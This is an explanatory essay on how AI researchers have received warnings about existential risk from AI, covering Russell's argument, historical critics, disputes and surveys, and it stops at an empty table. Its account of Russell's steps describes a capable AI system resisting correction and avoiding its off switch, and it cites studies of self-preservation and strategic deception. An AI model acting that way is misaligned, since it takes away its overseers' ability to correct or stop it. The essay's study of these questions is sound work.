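# How AI researchers respond to warnings about AI risk, and whether they take them as attacks on their field

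## What are the warnings, and in what sense could they be hostile to AI research?

Since the middle of the twentieth century, some scientists and philosophers have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, a danger they often call an existential risk. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, credit the mathematician Norbert Wiener with a clear statement of the problem in 1960, and list the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky among others who raised it. Many people who build AI have dismissed the warnings, and some have taken them as attacks on their work.

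The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned of the dangers of AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2023 a large group of AI scientists and company executives signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The subject reached national politics in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes a post in which Coxon wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger." Senior scientists at Anthropic and OpenAI backed the warning and a Pentagon official dismissed it, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

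### The argument in four steps

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, gave a version of the warning short enough to serve as a model. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) responds to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), which called the idea of an AI takeover a mythology. Russell's title recalls the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell's argument runs as follows.

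1. AI systems become very good at making decisions, where a good decision is one that serves the system's objective. Researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and superintelligence for AI that outperforms everyone at most of it.
2. The objective differs from what people want. Human values are hard to pin down, so designers specify them imperfectly.
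3. The system resists correction. Almost any task goes better if the system stays on and has more resources, so a capable system will seek both as a means to its task.
4. The result may be irreversible. A system with access to the internet and to most infrastructure could do damage that nobody can undo.

Russell supports the second step mathematically. When a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Suppose, for instance, that a controller divides ten units of water between cooling a factory (*x*) and leaving in the river (*y*), so that *x* + *y* = 10, and that its objective counts only production, which rises with *x*. The best score is at *x* = 10 and *y* = 0, which leaves the river dry even though nobody asked for that. This happens often rather than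 always because, if *y* did not compete with *x* for anything, the controller would gain nothing by changing it. The more of the world a system acts on, the more things compete with its objective. Russell compares the outcome to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

The third step rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on. In Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the machine avoids the off switch only because it cannot finish its task once switched off, so it needs no survival instinct. The argument also doesn't require the machine to be conscious, malicious or built soon. Dafoe and Russell point out that Bostrom expressly declined to claim that a breakthrough was near.

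Russell's assumption that a designer writes the objective down is now dated, because today's systems acquire much of their behaviour in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, therefore describes two ways an AI system can become misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its designers intended. The objective can be a poor proxy for the intended goal, as in Russell's second step, or the system can learn the wrong lesson from good training data. In one experiment of the second kind, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

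Russell did not present any of this as a case against AI research. His essay said that "no one in the field is calling for regulation of basic research", and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, reprinted the core of the essay, including that assurance, as a description of its own position. Russell asked researchers to change the field's goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, and to treat this as an ordinary part of AI, much as containment is an ordinary part of fusion research. The proposal is friendly, but it still implies that the central aim of most of the field is incomplete and would be dangerous if achieved.

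### The parties

Most AI researchers do capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more. AI safety researchers work on keeping AI systems, especially advanced ones, from causing serious unintended harm. Their work covers more than extinction risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, lists testing systems, securing test facilities and verifying designs as well as loss of control. AI ethics researchers study and oppose harms that AI already causes, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. The other groups are the companies that build and sell the largest systems, and campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that presses governments to restrict the most dangerous kinds of AI.

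Outsiders easily confuse AI safety with AI ethics, since both criticise unrestrained development, but their members mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They also found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record, though a single keyword from the other community's list was enough to count as mixed. Even so, the figure suggests that the two communities are not closed camps.

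The other boundaries are just as unclear. Russell wrote the textbook from which many capabilities researchers learned, founded a safety research centre at Berkeley and campaigned against autonomous weapons. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed the 2023 extinction statement (Popular Science, *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*). Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Warnings about AI research therefore often come from AI researchers, which makes it odd to call them hostile to the field.

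### Three kinds of hostility, and plain disagreement

A warning can be hostile to AI research by threatening its funding or its freedom to work. Researchers have reason to be sensitive to this because of the AI winters, which Lanier describes as periods when disappointment with AI drove funders away, startups crashed and careers ended. Lanier blames overpromising, and even a gloomy prediction of superintelligence is also a big promise about what AI can do. Whether a warning is hostile in this sense depends mostly on the policy that comes with it. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) of Russell's *Human Compatible* describes a dispute in which neither side threatened anyone's funding. It repeats the book's joke that the "skeptics" and the "believers" want the same things, listed in a different order: a few bright people starting on the problem, no panic and no ban on AI research.

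The October 2025 call went further, demanding a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Russell signed it but denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", since it would require only adequate safety measures. But a researcher whose aim is superintelligence would have to stop until other people were satisfied, and could reasonably see that as a restriction. A researcher who works on medical imaging has much less to fear from it.

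Warnings can damage the field's public standing even if they lead to no policy. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI supported the aim of the 2023 statement but thought such wording was "bound to create alarm" and asked for more specific warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people outside the laboratories increasingly hear the warnings as a safety alarm, while people inside may mean them as a thought experiment about probabilities. It adds that Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers.

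A warning can also accuse people in the field of doing wrong. Axios offers a comparison in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. Anyone who accepts the comparison will think badly of the engineers who keep building.

All of these differ from judging that the argument is mistaken, because a sound argument can reduce a field's funding and someone who wishes the field well can make a bad one. Lanier thinks the warnings are misdirected, and also thinks it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study deep learning, the technique behind current AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng expresses both disagreement and a sense of attack. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction,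 though he deeply disagrees with them, but he accuses an "anti-AI coalition" of searching for whatever arguments will slow progress.

### One sentence, heard four ways

Suppose a safety researcher tells a colleague who trains large AI models, "This research could end in human extinction." The researcher hasn't said how likely that is, how it would happen, who is to blame, or what anyone should do, so the colleague has to infer these things.

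If the researcher hears a factual claim, she will ask how the harm would happen and how likely it is, and she may dispute one of the four steps. The useful reply is an argument or evidence. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had come to roughly this position by the time he answered Dafoe and Russell in 2016. He apologised for having quoted an insult to Bostrom and insisted that scientists should assess statements about AI risk using data.

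The researcher may instead hear a threat to her funding or freedom and ask, "What do you want to stop?" To answer, the speaker has to name a policy and say what it would leave alone, rather than give more detail about misspecified objectives. Russell's 2014 assurance did this in one line. A speaker who supports the 2025 prohibition cannot honestly repeat that line without qualification.

A researcher who takes a warning as an attack on the field's reputation will probably defend the field's benefits. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, did so in an exchange with Elon Musk, saying that to argue against AI was to argue against safer cars and better diagnoses. Russell replied that nobody thinks nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity", and that accidents such as Chernobyl did more harm to nuclear power than any warning did. His reply is a good defence of the motives of people who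 warn about AI, but it doesn't show that the danger is real, so a listener who doubts the danger will find it irrelevant.

Finally, she may hear "you are doing something wrong". People answer that by defending their conduct, for example by saying that their own project is harmless or that a rival would build the system anyway. If the speaker meant only to describe a danger, he can say so. If he did mean to blame her, they have a moral disagreement that agreeing on the probability of disaster would not end.

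### Telling resistance from honest disagreement

Some researchers may reject the warnings through motivated reasoning, judging the argument by whether they like its conclusion. But rejecting the warnings isn't enough to show motivated reasoning, because the evidence leaves room for doubt. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 experimental studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including self-preservation and strategic deception. They rated the overall case "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. Many of the experiments used artificial settings, so their results may not carry over to real use. The grade covers systems up to mid-2025, and evidence from newer ones could change it. Three of the six authors list the Future of Life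 Institute as an affiliation, so hostility to the warnings is unlikely to explain the modest grade.

Russell has inferred from bad arguments that AI researchers are resisting the warnings. When a 2016 expert report said superhuman robots were probably impossible and gave no reasons, he suspected "tribalism", an instinct to unite against perceived attacks on AI. His suspicion is reasonable, but people also make bad arguments for views they sincerely hold.

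A better test would keep the argument fixed and vary what listeners would lose by accepting it. One group of researchers could read the four steps followed by a call for a ban, and another group the same steps followed by a call for more safety funding. If the first group found the steps themselves less convincing, the potential loss would be affecting their judgement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, ran a partly similar test, surveying 111 AI experts and randomly assigning each of them one of four readings, including an excerpt from Russell's essay. No reading changed opinions by a statistically significant amount, and Field suggests that defensiveness may be part of the reason. But only 87 people reached that stage of the survey, or about 22 per reading, too few to detect a modest effect. The readings also differed in content, so a difference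 in their effects would not have shown whether the potential loss was responsible.

Field's correlations are suggestive too, and just as hard to interpret. Experts who wanted AGI soon rated their agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI at 3.4 out of 5 on average, against 1.8 among those who would never build it. Wishful thinking would produce that pattern, but so would sound reasoning, since anyone who trusts the off switch has less reason to wait. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Field takes unfamiliarity as a likely cause of scepticism, but it could equally be a result, if people who find a subject implausible do not read about it. Experts can also accept the idea without knowing the term well, as 63% had at most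 heard of it, yet 51% agreed that advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control.

A gap between what researchers say publicly and what they say anonymously would suggest social pressure. The Center for AI Safety introduced its 2023 statement by noting that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and Fortune (2026) describes the extinction claim as long outside "career-safe" political speech. In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a researcher with ten years in the field recalls assuming that colleagues had good reasons not to worry, then later deciding that the main reasons why they didn't worry were cultural and historical. This is one person's interpretation of colleagues' motives, though the researcher had worked with them and once shared their view.

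The same tests apply to people who accept the warnings, since a safety researcher's career can depend on the danger being real. The safety researchers in Field's survey rejected the off-switch claim almost unanimously, with an average of 1.3. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the survey, and they may agree because they have studied the question or because the people around them hold the same view.

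## When did AI researchers start to hear warnings as attacks on their field?

AI researchers had learned to be wary of critics decades before many of them had heard of existential risk. Between 1965 and 1976, three academics published harsh assessments of the field. Hubert Dreyfus and James Lighthill thought that AI was failing, and Lighthill wrote his assessment for a government body that was deciding what to fund. Joseph Weizenbaum thought that some AI work was immoral. None of the three was mainly warning that machines would escape human control. Such warnings already existed, but they caused little open conflict with AI researchers until 2014, when famous people took them up.

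### Critics who thought AI was failing

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired Dreyfus, a philosopher, to evaluate its AI programme. He got the job through a brother who worked there, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, ran the programme (Brey 2001). *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus 1965) compared AI researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to make gold. Much of its evidence concerned promises the field had not kept. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in October 1960 the chess program he had written with Newell and a colleague lost to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus considered machine translation, on which five government agencies had spent about $16 million, the field's clearest failure.

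Dreyfus argued that people can cope with ambiguity and tell what matters in a situation without checking every detail, but that a digital computer, which works through separate and exactly defined steps, could not. He did not think all the money already spent was wasted, but he wanted researchers to face this problem "before we invest more time and money" in the existing approach. A funder who accepted his argument would have had good reason to stop paying for attempts to build intelligent machines. Paul Armer of RAND, who had expected an impartial critic, delayed publishing Dreyfus's paper. According to Wikipedia's *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Armer eventually decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to hold it back.

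Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, drafted a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which called Dreyfus irresponsible and his facts "almost always wrong". Some of the errors Papert found were serious. Dreyfus had treated the defeat of 1960 as the latest news about computer chess, although a newer program had beaten Dreyfus himself while his paper was in press. In a later paper, Dreyfus noted that a robot needed minutes to pick up a block and took this as a bad sign for robots that have to react quickly. Papert explained that the experimenters had chosen a slow electronic eye because it made their programs easier to write and change.

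Papert discussed budgets to make a technical point. Dreyfus had contrasted quick progress towards the moon with slow progress on machines that read print, and Papert answered that the moon project had 10,000 times the research money. He was much angrier about the suggestion that Simon had hidden his failures, and he had found that doubts about AI researchers' honesty lay behind many discussions of their work. So he took Dreyfus's paper as an attack, mainly on his colleagues' reputation. He also had a good case, since digital computers now play chess, translate and recognise images far better than Dreyfus thought they could. For language and images, though, they mostly learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules like those of the 1960s.

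Lighthill's assessment was much more directly connected with money. The head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked him for a report to help the council decide on applications for AI research. Lighthill was a Cambridge specialist in fluid dynamics with no background in AI. He described his report, *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. He approved in principle of advanced automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He saw the rest of AI, which he called "building robots", as a bridge between those two, worth supporting only if it helped them, and he thought it had contributed little to either. British funding for AI fell sharply afterwards. The report may not be the only cause, since a council that orders such a report probably has doubts already.

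John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, objected that Lighthill had left out the field's main purpose. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy wrote that AI studies how problems can be solved, whether by neurons or transistors. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether a brain or a computer is playing. Lighthill's scheme had no place for discoveries like the one programmers had made by experiment, that choosing which moves to examine matters more than scoring the final positions.

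McCarthy then partly agreed that the field had deserved the report. He wrote that too many researchers got a computer to do something new and reported it without explaining how the program worked. Others had invented general schemes for intelligence and published predictions that failed, and he wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form".

AI researchers could learn from this history that a hostile critic can cost the field its funding. They could also conclude, as McCarthy did and as Lanier later did from the AI winters, that researchers bring trouble on themselves by promising too much. Either lesson would make a warning about superintelligence unwelcome. Researchers who dismiss such a warning may be protecting their grants, or they may be sick of hype.

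It is hard to establish how much this experience still influenced researchers in the 2010s. Many of those who argued about superintelligence then had started their careers long after Lighthill's report. They could plausibly have learned the lesson from teachers or from later AI winters, but there is little direct evidence that they did.

### Weizenbaum and the freedom to do research

Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at MIT, known for a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist. Unlike Dreyfus, he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do some things even if they can. One was psychotherapy, because he feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. He also expected governments to use speech recognition, which the Defense Department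 was funding, to listen in on people. In today's terms, he was closer to AI ethics than to AI safety.

McCarthy wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book and circulated drafts of it. In an early draft, McCarthy (1976) said the book illustrated other writers' view that science is morally wrong, and complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them. Another draft linked the book to the "new left". In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) compared that label to "pinko" and "commie", and denied being against science or technology. He wanted people to recognise the harm technology does and to reduce it where it is too great. He ended by saying it was no wonder the two men talked past each other.

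McCarthy answered within days, and his answer shows unusually clearly what he feared. McCarthy (1976), *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, says that a movement to assess the effects of technology was trying to gain "power of approval over scientific work", and that Weizenbaum was helping it. Weizenbaum had called some research obscene. McCarthy thought that once people saw a colleague's work that way, many would start to ask how to prevent it, and he asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure of staying innocent. He also asked whether scientists should worry about what would happen if Senator Kennedy read Weizenbaum's book, and he asked Weizenbaum to say whether funding for AI should continue.

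Safety researchers would meet the same reaction forty years later, and in 1976 it had some basis. *A Computer and Its Man*, a review published by RAND, said the book's purpose was to show, among other things, that certain kinds of research "ought not to be done". Weizenbaum hadn't proposed a regulator, but McCarthy was right that a moral objection to research can lead to restrictions on it.

Some of McCarthy's colleagues at Stanford were far less alarmed. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought that even readers who already understood computers could benefit from "the challenge to sharpen our moral criteria". The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who also reviewed the book, found both "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading" in it. Like McCarthy, Sarasin (2022) found the book contradictory, and also thought it backward-looking and sweeping.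 Sarasin had no AI funding to defend and was rereading the book more than forty years after its German edition. McCarthy could therefore have been defensive about his field and still right about the book's faults. He also conceded several points to Weizenbaum and offered to debate him without discussing politics or the Defense Department.

Weizenbaum's book separated him from other AI researchers, and he later said he had come to take pride in this, according to doc.surf's copy of an encyclopedia article, *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

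### Earlier warnings about control

Norbert Wiener's warning of 1960 differed from all of these because he assumed that the machines would work. He argued that if people give a purpose to a machine they cannot stop in time, they had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program was among the machines Wiener had in mind, published a rebuttal in the same journal, denying that machines have a will of their own. But Wiener had not questioned anyone's honesty or asked any funder to withdraw. Dreyfus even cited him as someone taken in by exaggerated reports about chess programs.

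Almost fifty years later, in 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. He was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the interim report, stressed that the two situations were very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their own research to deal with sudden progress, while AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing.

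The panel doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Horvitz and Selman associated such fears with novels, films and futurists. One group on the panel suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The panel also wanted more research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion so that technical work could clarify how likely it was. It was early to reassure the public about an intelligence explosion if researchers still had to define it and work out its probability, and Horvitz and Selman did not give the scientists' reasons for feeling comfortable in the interim report.

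However, their tone was calm. They treated the warnings as a misunderstanding among the public and did not accuse anyone of wanting to harm AI. About five years later, Selman recalled in his *Intelligence Explosion* slides that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had struck the panel as too alarmist. He added that many AI researchers had since changed their minds because progress seemed to be speeding up, above all in machine perception.

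AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists among the panel's members Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who became two of the best-known sceptics. It also lists David McAllester, a professor in Chicago who chaired the discussions on long-term control and has described machines that design better versions of themselves as an "incredibly dangerous scenario". The reassuring report therefore did not represent every member's view.

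### 2014 and 2015: the warnings become famous

Russell began to speak about the risk at an AI conference in 2013, but the public argument started the following year. In April 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek argued in an article that the long-term effect of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a few months later. In October Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

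In 2009 the panel could still attribute such fears to science fiction, but by 2015 they also came from the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the leading AI textbook. Many journalists nevertheless described a conflict between celebrities and the people who built AI. *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, collects examples. A writer for Popular Science said that "genuine A.I. researchers" were not worried about superintelligence. Another journalist imagined Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, putting his head in his hands at what Musk and Hawking said.

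Ng supplied the most quoted line of the period, comparing worry about dangerous superintelligence with worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison makes the worriers look silly, but it also makes the argument that people might one day overcrowd Mars, but nobody has landed there yet, so nobody knows enough about the problem to work on it usefully. Ng's disagreement with Russell was therefore largely about when useful work can start, and someone could take either side without being hostile to AI or to its critics. Russell thought that the hardest questions might take decades to answer, in which case waiting until the danger is close would be a mistake.

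The Slate Star Codex post answered the celebrity story with a list of prominent AI researchers who took extreme risk or a coming intelligence explosion seriously. The list included Russell, McAllester, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on learning by trial and error. It shows that the concern existed inside the field, but not how common it was, because the blogger went looking for such people. Not everyone on the list was warning of danger. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, expected machines to surpass people and welcomed the idea.

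The blogger also denied that the field had split into two hostile camps. He said the sceptics kept arguing that nobody could see a path to human-level AI and that demands for bans on AI research were idiotic. He agreed with both points and thought the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. This agreement was a fair basis for good relations in 2015, but it weakened once some of the people giving warnings started to ask for bans.

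### The ITIF dispute

The bluntest accusation of hostility came from outside the laboratories, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that argues for pro-innovation policies. In December 2015 its president, Robert Atkinson, published a report that attributed the growing interest in AI safety to "Luddite-induced paranoia". The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

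Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, replied on Christmas Eve. They attributed three claims to Atkinson:

- The people who promote safe and beneficial AI are Luddites and "AI detractors".
- An arms race in autonomous weapons is nothing to worry about, and trying to stop one would harm AI research and national security.
- Research on keeping AI safe in the long term is unnecessary, and may reduce funding for AI.

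They answered the charge of Luddism by saying that thousands of AI researchers had signed two open letters that year, one supporting beneficial AI and the other opposing offensive autonomous weapons. They wrote that if Musk, Bill Gates, Alan Turing and Wiener were all Luddites, the word had lost its meaning. They said they wanted AI research to continue, and that keeping AI beneficial was the way to guarantee this.

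On weapons, they cited biologists and chemists, who had supported bans on biological and chemical weapons without damaging their own fields. This is a good answer to the fear that AI research as a whole would suffer. By making the comparison, they also conceded that they wanted to forbid one use of AI, so a researcher who worked on autonomous weapons had a real conflict with them.

On funding, they answered that AI had received more investment than ever before during the two years in which the debate intensified. Musk had given $10 million for research on beneficial AI, and the newly founded OpenAI had announced a billion dollars, much of it from Musk, whom Atkinson had named among his Luddites. These numbers make it hard to believe that the warnings had started a new AI winter. They don't prove that the warnings didn't reduce investment, since AI was improving quickly and funding might have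 grown even faster without them. Public alarm could also affect budgets years later, through regulation.

Russell and Tegmark also reversed the argument about funding, suggesting that if nobody worked on safety, accidents could destroy public confidence and slow AI research down. Their example was the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse of share prices in which automated trading played a part. They also accused Atkinson of appearing to suggest that researchers should hide risks to humanity to avoid any danger to their funding. This was their interpretation, but his third claim, as they reported it, does treat a possible loss of funding as a reason against studying a risk.

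ITIF was not persuaded, and in January 2016 it gave its annual "Luddite Award" to AI alarmists. Atkinson's own position was milder. In a remark that ITIF reproduced, he called Musk "the antithesis of a Luddite" but said he gave comfort to Luddites. Atkinson thought it reasonable to ask for safe and responsible development, and by then he objected more to the effect on the public than to the research itself: "The problem is their tone scares people."

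The dispute is weak evidence of how AI researchers saw the warnings, because Atkinson wasn't one. It does show that by the end of 2015, people who warned about AI risk were being accused all at once of being Luddites, threatening research funding and frightening the public. Russell and Tegmark took the accusation seriously enough to answer it point by point.

### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni, a researcher of much higher standing in the field than Atkinson, tried to settle the matter with data. In 2016 he had AAAI send a question to 193 of its Fellows, whom the society elects for distinguished work. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows answered:

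| Answer | Share of the 80 respondents |
|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. He combined the last two groups, which made up 92.5% of respondents, and published the result in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline that said experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

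The poll cannot support that headline because, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out in their reply, Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had taken part and chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted one of the people best known for worrying about AI as evidence that experts were not worried. The same answers would have justified the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, because most of them are decades away.

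They preferred an earlier survey by Bostrom and a colleague, which had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about the consequences of human-level machine intelligence. They wrote that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that it would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That question was much more relevant, but only 29 of the 100 had replied, and people who take the subject seriously may be more willing to answer. Dafoe was also an associate of Bostrom's institute, so neither side was neutral.

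Etzioni's article contained other signs of irritation. He complained that gloomy predictions leave out benefits such as fewer medical errors and car accidents, and he quoted an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom, a philosopher, to Donald Trump. The comparison suggests some animosity, though it came from only one person.

Bostrom accepted Etzioni's apology for the quotation. In his response, published on November 2, 2016, Etzioni also agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said a recent White House report on AI had eased some of his concern about this. The Future of Humanity Institute described his response as constructive. Etzioni did not withdraw his interpretation of the poll, and said time would tell who was right about the details.

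### From mockery to polite indifference

These disputes involved a few prominent people who wrote for the public. In 2026, David Krueger, an AI safety researcher who entered the field during the deep learning boom that began in 2012, published his memories of ordinary researchers. He recalls that they often dismissed *Superintelligence* as "philosophy". Russell's reputation helped less than an outsider might expect, because many of the younger researchers around Krueger worked on neural networks and thought of him as a representative of "good old-fashioned AI", the older approaches that their own methods were replacing.

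By 2016, as Krueger remembers it, open mockery had become less common. AI safety had its first workshop at a major machine learning conference, and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave the subject some respectability. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who later became one of the most prominent people to warn about AI risk, had gone from calling the concern nonsense to accepting that a few people should work on it.

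Krueger describes a typical conversation at a conference. He would tell a stranger that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. The stranger would call that cool and mention his own specialty, such as computer vision. When Krueger asked whether he worried about the danger too, the stranger would say that he didn't really, and that he mostly thought about his own research. Krueger felt that people were treating him like a cult member, politely changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

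This is one participant's memory, about ten years after the events, and he was already convinced that the danger was real. He also says that some hostility remained and that he still doesn't know why the strangers were indifferent. They may have wanted to avoid an uncomfortable subject, or they may have seen safety as another speculative specialty that deserved the same courtesy as any other and had no more bearing on their own work.

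## How many AI researchers share the concern, and how many reject it?

Krueger could only guess what the strangers he met at conferences thought, but surveys reach far more researchers. They suggest that few name extinction as their greatest worry about AI, though most think the field should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that about one in six sees safety work as a waste of time. The headline figures range from 3% to 77%, mainly because the survey questions differed widely.

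More than half of the researchers questioned in the newest survey favour slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That share combines those who want a slower pace with those who want a halt, which are very different demands. Some might also want a slowdown because of job losses or cyberattacks, so the figure isn't a count of researchers who expect AI to escape human control.

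A few months earlier, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines. The signatories see a real risk that progress will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They want the option of slowing down, but do not say that anyone should use it yet. The signatures show that the concern exists inside the companies, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many colleagues saw the statement and declined to sign.

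### The single greatest worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, from University College London (UCL). In June and July 2024, the team wrote to 99,516 authors of recent AI papers. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. About 5% finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the people invited. Roughly three quarters of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

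The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They then sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. These are some of the results:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
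| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and worry about what people will do with it. Some answers reject the warnings outright. One researcher feared what criminals, armies and greedy companies would do with AI, and added, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself". Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, called the results a corrective to media hype in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

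The 3.4% figure is easy to misread because the answers were widely spread and the category of existential risk is narrower than the warnings. Even the most common worry accounted for only about a tenth of the answers. As Karanam points out, a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI, which is a central part of the warnings. Others mentioned superintelligent or sentient systems (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) or the disempowerment of humanity (1.0%). These five categories add up to 12%, but the true share of researchers in them is probably a little lower because one answer could fall into several. So at most about one in eight researchers had a greatest worry similar to those in the warnings.

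### Whether researchers should be concerned at all

Field asked something quite different. He invited 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part, which is about 10%. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements bear directly on whether researchers accept the concern:

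| Statement | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
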